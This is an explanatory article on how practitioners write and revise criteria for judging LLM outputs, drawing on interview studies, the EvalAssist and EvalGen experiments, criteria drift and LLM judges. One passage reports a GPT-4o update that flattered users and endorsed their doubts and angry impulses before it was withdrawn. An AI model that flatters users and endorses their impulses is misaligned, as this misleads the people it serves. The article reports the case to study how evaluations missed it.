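# How people write criteria for judging AI-generated text, and how those criteria change as they work

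## What are evaluation criteria, and why do practitioners write their own?

Suppose a company uses a large language model (LLM), a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, to answer customer-support chats. Everyone on the team agrees that the answers should be helpful. Then they read one reply to an angry customer who wants a refund. The support manager calls it unhelpful because it never acknowledges the complaint. The engineer thinks it is fine because it states the refund policy correctly. The product manager only wants to know whether the customer got the money. They each meant something different by "helpful", but had not needed to explain what until they had a reply to judge.

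Evaluation criteria are the written statements that settle such questions. Each one specifies what an output must do or avoid to count as good in one respect, so that a person or a machine can judge it. Most of the people who write them are practitioners, meaning anyone who evaluates model outputs as part of building or running a product, including engineers, data scientists, designers, and specialists in the product's field such as lawyers. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, includes an example close to the case above, in which a support agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. The example splits "helpful" into separate criteria, which require that the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and based what it told the customer on the policy it had looked up. Other criteria can be checked without judging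 language. They require that the ticket is closed, the refund went through and stayed under a limit, and the conversation took no more than ten turns.

### The working vocabulary

The same few terms recur throughout the research on how people arrive at such lines. The examples below all belong to the support chatbot.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension | The aspect of quality that a criterion is about | Empathy |
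| Criterion | A written statement of what an output must do or avoid to count as good in one respect | "The reply acknowledges the customer's frustration." |
| Rubric | A set of criteria, or one criterion with a scale and a description of each level | Empathy from 1 (ignores the complaint) through 2 (stock apology) to 3 (refers to what went wrong) |
| Assertion | A pass-or-fail check that implements a criterion, as code or as a prompt to an LLM judge | A line of code that fails any refund above the limit |
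| LLM judge | A language model that grades outputs against written criteria in its prompt | A second model reads the reply and answers yes or no: "Did it explain the resolution clearly?" |
| Direct assessment | Judging each output alone against a criterion and a scale | This reply gets a 2 for empathy |
| Pairwise comparison | Judging which of two outputs better meets a criterion | Reply A shows more empathy than reply B |

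*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of rubrics in AI to educational measurement and sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the evaluation. A holistic rubric gives one overall verdict, an analytic rubric scores each dimension separately, and an atomic rubric, like Anthropic's lines about the refund, reduces every criterion to a yes-or-no question.

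Wording matters more when an LLM does the grading, because it relies almost entirely on its prompt. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) describes an LLM judge that Lubos and colleagues built to check software requirements. The prompt names a quality, explains what it means, and requires a "yes" or "no" answer. The judge agreed moderately with human experts on simple requirements and poorly on complex ones. It used Llama-2, which has long been superseded, but the set-up is still common.

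### What to assess, how to measure it, and how good is good enough

*Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that a single criterion can combine. A construct is what a team wants to assess, such as accuracy. A measurement makes the construct observable, for example through a user rating, an expert's opinion or an automatic score. Measurements that produce numbers are metrics. The paper reserves "criterion" for the standard that a result has to reach. In its example, the construct is accuracy, the measurement is the F₁-score, and the criterion is that F₁ exceed 0.95. (F₁ is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of flagged items that are correct and recall *R* is the share of correct items that the system found.)

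A team can succeed at one of these jobs and fail at the next. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed a researcher on case-management software who had called a meeting to settle what her team was evaluating. She discovered that designers, product managers and engineers had been talking about different things. They agreed on groundedness, which is whether a response says only what its source document supports. The product managers could understand it, and by her account it was the option they rejected least. The team then had a construct and a score, but nobody answered when she asked whether the company would pull the product for bad scores, so it had no criterion in the narrow sense of the word.

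Hardly anyone separates these terms so strictly. *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (Zhou, Daumé and colleagues, 2022), a study of natural language generation (NLG), uses "quality criteria" for the constructs. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a set of documentation guidelines for LLM judges, uses "evaluation criteria" for the means of putting a concept into operation. Even van der Maden and colleagues call the search for constructs "extracting evaluation criteria" in their own overview of practices. Most papers about evaluation tools use "criteria" for constructs, measurements and thresholds alike, which fits how people write them. Someone who types "explains the refund in under 100 words" has chosen a construct (conciseness), a measurement (a word count) and a threshold (under 100) at once, probably without noticing that these were separate decisions.

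### Why not borrow criteria?

Practitioners write their own criteria, although this is slow and many tests are already published, because benchmark scores don't show whether a product's replies follow, for example, the company's refund policy. The guide *AI Evals* separates model benchmarks, which compare general-purpose models on shared tasks such as graduate-level science questions, from product evals, which check a particular product on its own tasks. Benchmark scores do help a team choose a model to start from, and some practitioners interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues consulted public leaderboards for this. None reported running a full benchmark suite to evaluate a product in use, and one described such benchmarks as "bordering on useless" for that purpose.

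*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern among teams that run AI agents, systems in which a model carries out several steps and uses tools. Interviews covering 20 deployments found that 75% had no benchmark set (a collection of tasks with expected outputs). Teams in regulated fields had no public data to build one from. Others customised the product so heavily for each client that a standard test would not have fitted any of them.

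Criteria also depend on who the output is for. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, had LLM judges compare two models' answers to programming problems from the viewpoint of different users. On the original benchmark prompts, one model won 3% of the comparisons when the judges took a beginner's viewpoint and 91% when they took an advanced user's. No human beginner took part in those comparisons, so the figures are better evidence of how much criteria can change a verdict than of what beginners want. Still, a swing of that size makes it hard to call either model better without specifying the user.

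Chehbouni and colleagues argue instead that people who set up LLM judges should draw on criteria that evaluation experts have already defined, and that anyone who proposes a new criterion should explain how they validated it. They advise against ad hoc definitions. This is sound advice for a dimension like summary quality, which researchers have defined and redefined for decades. It helps less when the criterion is whether a response follows one company's refund policy. Chehbouni and colleagues partly acknowledge this limit, since they also ask users to consider whether a borrowed definition still holds in its new setting.

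### How impressions become criteria

The *Results-Actionability Gap* interview study offers the closest look at how practitioners turn a vague sense of quality into a list of criteria. Between February and May 2025, its first author interviewed 19 practitioners by video for 45 to 60 minutes each. Six were researchers, four designers, four software engineers, three data scientists and two marketing professionals. Their employers ranged from firms with fewer than five people to Fortune 500 companies, in fields including health care, law and education. Nearly all of them built on models that someone else had trained. The study recruited participants through professional networks, social media and industry conferences, and it relied on their accounts of their work rather than direct observation.

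Twelve of the 19 began with what they called vibe checks, which were informal, unstructured looks at how the system behaves before anyone defines a measure. Most struggled to describe what this involved beyond a gut feeling, but some vibe checks were quite orderly. A designer working on a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, asked herself whether each line sounded like a real person speaking, and recorded a score out of ten in a very large spreadsheet. A data scientist who built summarisation tools for law enforcement used his early prompting to decide what to look for, then generated a larger batch of outputs under varied settings for users to rate.

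Fourteen participants described turning such impressions into explicit criteria. The fullest account comes from a researcher at a small educational-platform company. Whenever he liked or disliked an output, he tried to "dissect my vibing", asking himself what exactly had put him off. Over time his answers grew into a long list of quality markers, which he gave to a language model as evaluation criteria. He found it useful when the model picked out specific passages and showed how they were strong or weak, but he did not want a score and made the decision himself. He kept the material in a shared document and expected to update it later. That expectation fits what researchers call criteria drift, in which people's criteria change as they grade outputs.

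By the paper's count, only three of the 19 participants actively used LLM judges. That count leaves out this researcher, presumably because he made the final judgment himself, so at least four participants let a model do some of the reading. Another participant had considered LLM judges and rejected them as a "black box".

Participants also described replacing a broad word with a narrower phrase:

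- "Useful" became "saves money or improves quality".
- "Appropriate" became "appropriate tone and persona for context".
- "Engaging" became "storyline quality and interaction effectiveness".

These are modest improvements, because two people could accept any of the new phrases and still grade the same output differently. A team could check "saves money", but not by reading one output. "Improves quality" is about as vague as the word it replaced, and the new version of "appropriate" still contains "appropriate". The participant who supplied that last example, a researcher in media content filtering, pointed out that a rule about appropriate content that works elsewhere fails in a music catalogue, where the lyrics contain every bad word there is and one artist goes by the name Child Abuse.

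### Are vibe checks a stage or a permanent need?

Van der Maden and colleagues suggest that informal, interpretive practices may be necessary adaptations to language models, and that researchers ought to support and systematise these practices instead of trying to replace them. They give four reasons. Product teams use general-purpose models that they cannot retrain, so they have to discover how the model behaves on their task. The same prompt can produce different outputs, and users legitimately disagree about which output is right, so there is no fixed set of correct answers to check against. Teams can rarely tell from a low score whether to fix the prompt, the retrieval of documents or the model. And new evaluation frameworks often take more effort to learn than they seem to be worth.

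The best of these reasons is that nobody can list the right outputs in advance, so somebody has to read what the system produces and judge it. The difficulty of acting on scores is a weaker reason, because impressions can be hard to act on too. In the study, a tester, a young Black woman, told one team that its chatbot seemed patronizing. The team had not noticed this, and her remark did not make clear whether to change the tone, the persona or the length of the replies. The example also shows that the result of a vibe check depends on who does it. The last reason, the effort of learning a framework, applies to today's tools, and tools get easier to learn.

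Companies that advise developers tend to see informal checking as something a team outgrows. Anthropic says intuition and manual testing can take a team surprisingly far, but only through the early prototypes. Once a product has many users, it says, someone reports that the agent feels worse after a change, and the team can only guess and check to verify it. Anthropic says its own coding product, Claude Code, began with quick iteration based on feedback from employees and users. The team later moved to formal tests, first of narrow qualities like concision and then of complex ones like over-engineering. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, a guide for developers, lists "vibe-based evals", or relying on the sense that the system seems to be working, as an anti-pattern.

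The two camps disagree less than this suggests. Van der Maden and colleagues also describe a "formalization journey" from ad hoc checks towards systematic evaluation, which 11 of their participants were trying to make. Anthropic still wants people to check the LLM judges. The two camps still disagree about whether a mature team can ever do without the informal reading.

One instructive example is the update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025. The update flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that its experts hold "vibe checks" before each launch, and that some of them had felt the model was slightly off. But the formal tests looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI released the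 update on the strength of those results, which it later called the wrong decision.

This is good evidence that people can sense a fault for which no one has written a test. But according to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. A feeling that something is off carries little weight against favourable results. A specific criticism, such as "The model agrees with claims that it should question", might have carried more. After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. The case supports van der Maden and colleagues' view that such impressions are valuable, and Anthropic's view that they need to be turned into something a colleague can check.

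Three surveys give no clear sign that informal reading of outputs has declined as the field has matured. In 2022, before ChatGPT, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 18 people who worked on text generation and surveyed 61, most of them researchers. Of those surveyed, 77% always or often examined outputs by hand, and only 38% of that group usually followed a formal method. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024) studied product teams at Microsoft through 26 interviews and a survey in which 182 responses concerned LLM components. In that survey, 76.6% of respondents reported manual effort. (Van der Maden and colleagues misreport this figure as a share of the teams' effort.) One interviewee said the hardest thing had been to answer "What is a bug?" In the 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, 74% relied on people to verify outputs.

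The percentages are nearly identical mostly by coincidence. The surveys asked different questions of different populations, and the 74% in the survey by Pan and colleagues is about 23 of 31 respondents. As rough evidence, though, the surveys don't suggest that people are giving up reading outputs by hand.

Evaluation methods have changed a good deal since 2022. That year, 85% of respondents regularly used automatic metrics, typically ones that count the words an output shares with a reference text, and 54% thought it good practice to run as many as possible. By 2024, 57% of the Microsoft respondents had defined custom metrics for their own product, often with expert help. Among them, 50.6% used LLM judges but only 33.8% had established clear rubrics, which suggests that some teams started using LLM judges before they had written clear rubrics. In the 2025 survey, about 16 of the 31 respondents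 used LLM judges. Every team in the case studies that used them also kept human reviewers. These teams typically sent experts the cases where the judge had low confidence, along with a random sample of the rest.

None of these surveys can show whether vibe checks are a stage that individual teams pass through. New teams keep starting, so a survey will always include many that are at an early stage, even if every team later moves on to written criteria and automated checks. Answering the question would require following the same teams from first prototype to mature product. Van der Maden and colleagues propose such longitudinal work, which their own study could not provide because it interviewed each person only once, within a four-month period.

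## What do people write when they are asked to define quality?

The practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed worked on different products, so their accounts can't show how much two people would disagree about the same output. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments*, gave 15 people the same tasks and logged the criteria they wrote. The study mainly compared direct assessment with pairwise comparison, but the logs also show what people write when asked to turn a word like "inclusive" into a criterion.

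### The EvalAssist experiment

The participants used EvalAssist, an IBM tool for writing criteria and trying them out on an LLM judge. All 15 worked at the company, had evaluated models before and held technical jobs, such as software engineer, data scientist or research scientist. Some had already used the tool. They wrote criteria for three tasks:

- They judged summaries of a news article on preference, which is overall liking used as a single dimension, without saying what makes an output better. One article reported the auction of a dress that Vivien Leigh wore in *Gone with the Wind*.
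- They judged emails about an office Christmas party on inclusivity. Several models had written the emails, which varied in how inclusive they were.
- They judged answers from a human-resources (HR) chatbot on groundedness. In one case, someone had asked about using a corporate credit card to upgrade a work trip to business class.

Each participant did every task twice, once with each judging method. For direct assessment, they wrote a question or description and a set of options such as "Yes" and "No". For pairwise comparison, they only had to describe what the better output should be like, which could take a single sentence. They could also enter the verdict they expected, and EvalAssist showed whether the judge agreed.

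When a participant ran a criterion, the judge first wrote a free-form assessment. EvalAssist then gave the judge the possible answers and selected the one to which the judge assigned the highest probability. A summary of the assessment served as the explanation. The tool repeated the process with the options in a different order to catch positional bias, a judge's tendency to favour an option because of where it appears. Under pairwise comparison, the judge compared every output with every other one, so four summaries needed six comparisons. A summary that beat two of the other three had a win rate of 67%.

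The available judges were Mixtral, two sizes of Llama 3 and Prometheus 2. All are far behind current models, so the study is better evidence about its participants than about what an LLM judge can do today.

### How much each dimension leaves to the writer

Ashktorab and colleagues chose dimensions that differed in how specific they were, and "preference" was the least specific. Evaluators often judge summaries on cohesiveness, consistency, fluency and relevance, but participants given only "preference" had to decide which aspect of a summary mattered before they could describe a good one.

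The criterion "inclusivity" identifies which aspect of the email to judge, but not how to judge it. Someone still has to decide whom the email should include and what it must do to include them.

Groundedness is the least open to interpretation, because it has an established definition and a source document to check against. In principle, the participants only had to word that definition so that a judge could follow it.

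### Four ways for an email to be inclusive

Two of the researchers sorted the finished criteria by how participants had interpreted each dimension. They found four readings of "inclusive", some of which contradict each other. The last column of the table illustrates this by showing what each criterion implies for one of the study's emails. That email has the subject line "Multicultural Holiday Celebration" and invites staff to the event, mentions Christmas trees, Hanukkah menorahs, Kwanzaa kinaras and Diwali lamps, and asks for gifts under $20.

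| Reading of "inclusive" | What the participant's criterion required | Verdict on the email |
|---|---|---|
| Name every culture | Mentions of holidays such as Christmas, Hanukkah, Kwanzaa and Diwali | Pass |
| Name no culture | No terms specific to a gender, race, ethnicity or culture | Fail |
| Favour no culture | No favoured religion, and no denominational words | Fail |
| Keep it affordable | A gift price within a $40 budget | Pass |

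The email fails the "favour no culture" criterion only because the criterion's author also banned denominational words. Without that ban, an email that gives four traditions equal prominence could pass. The $40 criterion came from one participant, who took inclusivity to mean financial inclusivity. That reading is sensible for an office gift exchange, but nobody else seems to have thought of it.

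For summaries, participants interpreted preference in six ways. Some wanted a summary to be factual, cover the key points, be short (one set the length at about 20% of the article), be grammatical, or include particular details. Others didn't specify a quality and asked the judge for the "best" summary.

For the HR answers, participants asked that the response be grounded in the document, follow company policy, contain no hallucinations (invented content) or simply be correct. One policy criterion was whether the employee had claimed only the fare that the policy allows. This checks the employee's expenses, but a chatbot could give a grounded answer to an employee who then breaks the rules.

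### Did the more specific dimension produce more agreement?

Groundedness and inclusivity each had four interpretations, so by this count people understood groundedness no more consistently than inclusivity. Ashktorab and colleagues conclude that people interpreted the tasks in significantly different ways, however specific the instructions were.

The counts are weak evidence for this. Each reading counts once no matter how many participants held it, so the gift budget, which only one person thought of, adds as much as a reading that ten people shared. Each dimension also came with its own kind of text, so a difference between dimensions could be due to the difference between emails and HR answers.

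It is more useful to ask whether the readings would lead to different verdicts. For inclusivity they clearly would, since no email can both name every holiday and name none. The readings of preference conflict less. A good summary could be factual, short and grammatical and still cover the main points, although two people who weighted these differently might rank the same summaries differently. For groundedness, "supported by the document" and "no hallucinations" mean nearly the same thing. "Correct" is a separate requirement, but it would change the verdict only in certain cases, such as when the HR document was out of date and the chatbot repeated an old rule. So the more specific dimension probably narrowed the disagreement, even though it didn't reduce the number of readings. This is an inference from the published examples, and counts of participants for each reading would be a better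 test.

Participants rated the summarisation task as more mentally demanding than the HR task, by about 0.8 points on a five-point scale. This offers a little support for the idea that an open dimension leaves more work to the writer, but it could also be that comparing summaries with a news article is tiring.

Detailed definitions seem to help people apply someone else's criterion. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) tested definitions of the same quality at different levels of detail. As the definitions became more detailed, people's judgements became more consistent and matched the researchers' expectations more often. With the detailed definitions, the match reached 94.4%. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, warns that vague criteria can lower agreement between evaluators, but adds that specifying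 an evaluation well also has drawbacks.

The EvalAssist participants had to write the definition themselves. A team can agree to measure inclusivity, write a detailed criterion and get consistent grades from everyone who uses it, even though half the team would have written the opposite one. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend that the people with a stake in the product, including its users, decide explicitly what a word like "inclusive" means before anyone relies on an LLM judge.

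Results from LLM judges also suggest that narrower dimensions aren't always easier to agree on. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical method from educational testing to measure judges' reliability on a set of conversations. It rated their reliability on groundedness as borderline, at 0.70 to 0.73, while the figures for naturalness, coherence and engagingness, which sound vaguer, ranged from 0.70 to 0.87.

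*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of research on text generation, compared LLM judges with human evaluators across 70 papers. They agreed moderately well on overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were around 0.4 or lower. People and LLM judges can apparently agree that one text is better than another without agreeing on what is good about it. Preference is therefore a poor guide to what needs fixing, though it is convenient for choosing the better text.

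### Researchers use the same names for different things

The EvalAssist participants wrote their criteria on the spot. Researchers who publish evaluations of generated text have more time, but their criteria are no more uniform.

*Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 165 papers from 2000 to 2019 in which people assessed generated text. It found 478 evaluations, each of a single quality. The papers used 204 different names for these qualities, but after comparing the definitions and the questions put to evaluators, Howcroft and colleagues concluded that there were only 71 distinct criteria. The papers gave no definition for 279 of the 478 evaluations, didn't report the question for 311, and didn't name the criterion for 98.

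The figure of 71 is uncertain. Howcroft and colleagues tested whether their annotators assigned the same standard criterion to the same evaluation. In the last test before they finalised their guidelines, the highest agreement score was 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They attribute the low agreement partly to how little the papers disclosed.

*The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) cites three papers from 2020 that all reported results for "fluency". One defined it as being grammatical and syntactically well formed, another required correct grammar and sound logic, and the third offered little beyond the word "fluency" itself. A grammatical sentence can still be stilted or illogical, so a system could score higher than its competitors in one of these evaluations and lower in another.

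Their taxonomy lists 111 standard criteria and sorts them partly by what the evaluator compares the output with. Some criteria need only the output, while others compare it with the input, a target output or something external, such as the facts. This distinction helps explain what went wrong in the HR task. Participants who asked whether the document supported the answer had specified what to compare it with, but the one who asked for "the most clear and correct answer" left that choice to the judge.

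Belz and colleagues suggest identifying a criterion by asking "What does this evaluation consider a better system to be?" A practitioner can ask the same question about a single output. For the office email, one person might answer "one that mentions more cultures" and another "one that mentions fewer", which would reveal their disagreement before anyone starts grading.

The more recent meta-analysis by Yang and colleagues covers far more papers. They used language models to extract information from 14,171 conference papers published between 2020 and 2025, and found 7,418 distinct names for quality criteria. That number overstates the variety, because "fluency" and "Fluency" are counted separately. The model that sorted the names into standard criteria was given only the names, without definitions. It could link "faithfulness" to "meaning preservation", but it would have put all three versions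 of "fluency" under the same heading.

In a smaller manual check, two annotators looked at 183 uses of automatic metrics in 50 papers. In only 21% of cases, both agreed that the paper stated which quality the metric was supposed to measure. The stated qualities also differed, even for the same metric. BLEU, a common word-overlap metric, was meant to measure coherence, content retention or relevance, depending on the paper.

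Chehbouni and colleagues single out summarisation as a task where this matters, because different ways of measuring quality capture different ideas of a good summary. Practitioners therefore gain very little by adopting an expert's criterion in name only.

### What the finished criteria look like

The final criteria in the EvalAssist study differed as much in form as in meaning. The shortest was "The email is inclusive." A longer one was that the email should celebrate more than Western traditions, invite employees to contribute their own customs and use inclusive language throughout.

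Some participants wrote if-then rules. In the HR task, one participant wrote that an answer was good if it referred to the travel and expense policy and bad if it made exceptions to known rules. Others stated what an output should avoid, as in "The summary does not repeat unimportant details." A few gave examples, such as a "Happy Holidays!" message for "Yes" and a "Merry Christmas!" one for "No".

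Examples like these can clarify what a criterion means. The criterion here required only that the email take all employees into consideration, which hardly anyone would dispute. The pair of greetings shows that the person who wrote the criterion thought mentioning Christmas excluded people, and a colleague who wanted every holiday named would notice the disagreement at once.

Scales ranged from two options to four or more. Adding options didn't necessarily make a criterion clearer, because some participants defined them by repeating the question. One defined "Yes" as "The email is inclusive" and "No" as "The email is not inclusive", which gave the judge no additional information.

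Participants also used the criterion to tell the judge how to work. In pairwise comparison, some told it to review each summary independently, even though the method depends on comparing them. Ashktorab and colleagues attribute this partly to the tool, which didn't show participants the prompt their text would be inserted into. They suggest showing the prompt and offering examples that people can adapt.

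### How participants revised their criteria

The most common change under direct assessment was making a definition more specific (37% of changes), followed by switching to a different judge model (18%). The table gives examples of participants' edits to the text.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| More specific definition | The email should mention different cultures and holidays | It should also use terms "such as holiday and festive" |
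| More general definition | "all cultures, backgrounds, genders, etc." | "all cultures, and backgrounds" |
| More specific option | "focuses on only one culture" | "focuses on only one holiday, group, or culture" |
| Fewer options | Absolutely, Somewhat, No | Yes, No |
| More options | Yes, No | Excellent, Good, Average, Poor |
| Added exclusion | "accurate and concise" | The same, plus "no fake data generated outside of reference" |

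These categories describe changes in a criterion's wording better than changes in what it requires. The researchers classed the removal of "genders, etc." as making the criterion more general, but the new version requires less. An email that welcomed every culture but assumed that all the engineers were men would fail the original and could pass the revision. The added exclusion seems redundant, because a summary containing fake data was already inaccurate. The participant may have wanted to spell out one kind of inaccuracy that the judge had missed.

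In the study based on item response theory, more detailed instructions tended to make LLM judges more consistent across prompts, and changing the number of options on the scale affected how reliably they measured quality.

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study of a team developing a chatbot, found the same tendency towards detail. Experts reviewed the chatbot's outputs alongside an LLM judge's ratings, and their criteria became more descriptive, mainly because they clarified the statements and questions that guided the judge. In both studies, people could see a judge's verdicts as they revised their criteria, so neither study shows whether they would have added as much detail for a human colleague.

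These participants were trying to get a satisfactory result from a whole system, of which the criterion was one part, and 18% of the changes only swapped the judge. One AI engineer kept the same definition throughout the HR task while changing the judge model and the options. The definition covered whether the answer was factually correct, included related information, and was clear and concise. A low rating could have meant that the answer was wrong, incomplete or long-winded, and changing the judge would not have shown which. Some participants even changed their expected verdict to match the judge's.

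Participants revised their criteria for various reasons. One realised from the judge's explanations that the criteria could be more specific. Another simplified and rephrased a criterion after EvalAssist reported positional bias, a change that had more to do with getting a stable answer from the judge than with what makes a summary good. A participant in the email task found that several rounds of refinement couldn't fix the judge's shortcomings, and complained that the model "didn't enforce my criteria". A revised criterion may therefore reflect a better idea of quality or just a workaround for a particular model, and its text doesn't always show which.

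### Too narrow and too vague

Ashktorab and colleagues found that criteria consistently tended to become more specific to the task, and some ended up fitting only one article. The clearest example required the summary to describe the dress worn by Vivien Leigh, with details of price and date. This criterion would work well for the auction story but reject every summary of any other article.

Some participants made the opposite mistake and left the judge model to interpret terms they never defined, such as "inclusive" or "grounded". A criterion like "Which is the best summary?" can be applied to any article, but its author can't tell whether the judge chose a summary for its accuracy, its brevity or something else.

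A criterion can be specific about the concept it judges and still be general, as long as it isn't tied to one answer. The participant who asked for words like "holiday" and "festive" wrote a criterion that applied to any holiday email, while the one who mentioned Vivien Leigh had specified the answer. A criterion for summaries can require the main event, the people involved and any figures in the headline without containing a fact from the article. Ashktorab and colleagues call for a balance between specific and general criteria, but adding this kind of detail needn't make a criterion less general.

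The experiment may have encouraged the narrow criteria. Someone comparing a few summaries of one article has no immediate reason to write criteria that apply to other articles. The researchers recommend showing people varied articles and outputs while they write, and suggest a tool could pick a diverse sample from a large dataset. They didn't test whether this works, and they acknowledge that their study explored only small-scale use.

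### Judging one output or comparing two

At the end, 7 of the 15 participants said they preferred direct assessment and 4 preferred pairwise comparison. The other 4 said that their preference depended on the task or that they wanted to combine the methods.

People who preferred direct assessment liked the control and detail it gave them. One pointed out that bad outputs can still be ranked, but the ranking doesn't show whether any of them is acceptable. This is a strong argument for anyone deciding whether to release a product, because pairwise comparison can identify the best of four misleading HR answers, which the company still shouldn't send to an employee.

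People who preferred pairwise comparison found it easier to write criteria for. One said that the "goodness" of a summary is abstract and broad, and another was glad not to have to think about rubrics. But because writers can say which of two summaries is better without defining "good enough", they can put off the hardest part of the criterion. One undecided participant would use direct assessment for classification or compliance and pairwise comparison to find the best result. Ashktorab and colleagues similarly suggest using direct assessment to filter out weak responses, then pairwise comparison to rank the rest.

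The 7–4–4 split comes from too few people to show what practitioners in general prefer, and the interface may have influenced it. Direct assessment showed the judge's explanations next to the results. In pairwise comparison, participants had to click on a result and read several explanations to understand a ranking, and some never noticed the explanations. Participants rated the explanations 0.73 points out of five more helpful under direct assessment. They also ran the judge more often with direct assessment, which the researchers take as a sign of engagement, but it could equally mean that rubrics take more attempts to get right.

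### Starting from an empty box

In *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, an earlier study by the same IBM group, Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight practitioners while they used EvaluLLM, a tool in which an LLM judge compares the outputs of several models. All eight had to find the best model for writing news headlines. They had even less to start from, because the tool gave them a blank text box for their criteria. The paper calls them domain experts, but their expertise was in evaluating models, since most were data scientists and none had a job title in journalism.

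Without guidance, people often used the same format, naming a criterion, defining it and assigning it a score. Some also wrote step-by-step evaluation procedures, although the tool required only the criteria. These procedures resemble the instructions EvalAssist participants wrote for the judge, which suggests that people who know how LLM judges work find it hard to describe quality without also explaining how to grade it.

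Participants tended to start with accuracy and turn to style later. They linked this to how projects develop, since clients first want to know whether the model gets the answer right. Accuracy may also come first because it is easier to write down. A data scientist can check a headline against the story more easily than they can explain why an accurate headline is dull.

Several participants wanted more than a blank box for writing their criteria. One called it "too simple" and asked for templates to edit, and others would have liked more examples or a few ready-made features to select. They also wanted separate results for each criterion, because a single win rate doesn't show the trade-offs between them. The researchers proposed templates in which users could nest criteria, weight them and attach sample outputs. Templates would give people a structure, but someone using one labelled "inclusivity"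 would still have to decide how it applies to holidays.

Participants had trouble working out their criteria, as well as wording them for a model. One said it could be "hard in your own mind" to work out what makes a title good. Another struggled because the tool made him define his criteria before he saw any headlines. Pan and colleagues suggest that seeing the outputs might have helped him say what he wanted and what he didn't.

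## How do criteria change as people grade more outputs?

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners who could read the outputs while they worked on their criteria, unlike Pan and colleagues' participant. Reading the outputs helped them say what they wanted, but it also made several of them doubt criteria they had already accepted. The researchers named this change "criteria drift".

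### The EvalGen study

The researchers recruited participants through a Twitter post addressed to anyone interested in "who validates the validators", and took the first nine respondents who had experience building LLM products. The nine included software engineers, machine-learning scientists, startup executives and independent consultants. On a video call, each person spent up to 40 minutes thinking aloud while using EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, writes assertions for them and keeps the assertions that best match the user's grades. A ten-minute interview followed.

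The researchers gave participants a prompt to check because the participants' own work might have been confidential. The prompt was for named entity recognition, which means picking out the people, companies and other named things in a text. GPT-3.5-Turbo, now long out of date, had run it on 100 tweets. The prompt asked for a bulleted list of up to three well-known entities from each tweet, with a one-sentence description of each. Entities had to be covered by a source like Wikipedia, and the model was not to extract hashtags. Three participants edited the prompt, and one of them turned it into a sentiment-analysis task.

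Criteria seem to have little room to drift in this task, since checking whether a list contains a hashtag is probably much simpler than judging whether an email is inclusive.

Participants first skimmed the table of outputs. EvalGen then gave them three ways to begin:

- Six asked GPT-4 to suggest criteria based on the prompt.
- One wrote a criterion and then asked for suggestions.
- Two graded between five and ten outputs first, marked two to four of them as bad, and then asked for suggestions.

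Participant P9, one of the two who graded first, chose that option because it seemed to need the least thought, but came to see it as "the correct thing to do". Whichever way they began, all nine participants edited a list that GPT-4 had drafted. They typically removed some of its suggestions and added one or two criteria of their own.

They then graded outputs one at a time as good or bad, and could explain a bad grade in words. Each grade applied to the whole output, so a bad grade alone didn't show which criterion the output had failed. At the end, EvalGen reported the coverage of the assertions it had chosen (the share of bad outputs they caught) and their false failure rate (the share of good outputs they wrongly failed).

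### A circular problem

Shankar and colleagues saw a "catch-22" in which people needed criteria to grade outputs, but had to grade outputs, and especially explain why the bad ones were bad, to find their criteria. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

Participants who graded some outputs before settling their first list of criteria still refined the criteria as they graded more, and they went back to change earlier grades. One participant, P9, said that giving feedback on bad outputs first had helped to put the criteria into words.

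People can start grading before their criteria are final. They can grade a few outputs with a rough criterion, then use those grades to improve it. However, the first grades are then based on a standard they no longer use.

### Adding criteria and rereading old ones

Five of the nine participants (P2, P5, P6, P8 and P9) changed their criteria in two ways, one of which was adding a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output. EvalGen made this awkward because people couldn't return to their list of criteria while grading. They had to wait for every candidate assertion to run, click past the results and start the process again. Three participants went back to refine their criteria, and more than half said they wanted to do this more. Some of the evidence for added criteria therefore comes from what people said they wanted to do.

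The same five participants also reinterpreted criteria they had already listed. P2 and P8 each had a criterion that the extracted entities should be proper nouns. At first they gave a bad grade to any output containing an entity that wasn't one. After noticing that the number of proper nouns varied between outputs, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

Suppose the model had extracted "Nike", "LeBron James" and "sneakers" from a tweet. This output fails under the first reading because "sneakers" is a common noun, but passes under the second because two of the three entities are proper nouns. Someone could switch readings without rewording the criterion, since "the entities are proper nouns" is loose enough to fit both.

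Adding a criterion can only make the list stricter, so the outputs that need rechecking are those already graded good. If a criterion is relaxed from "all" to "most", the list becomes more lenient, and the outputs graded bad need rechecking instead.

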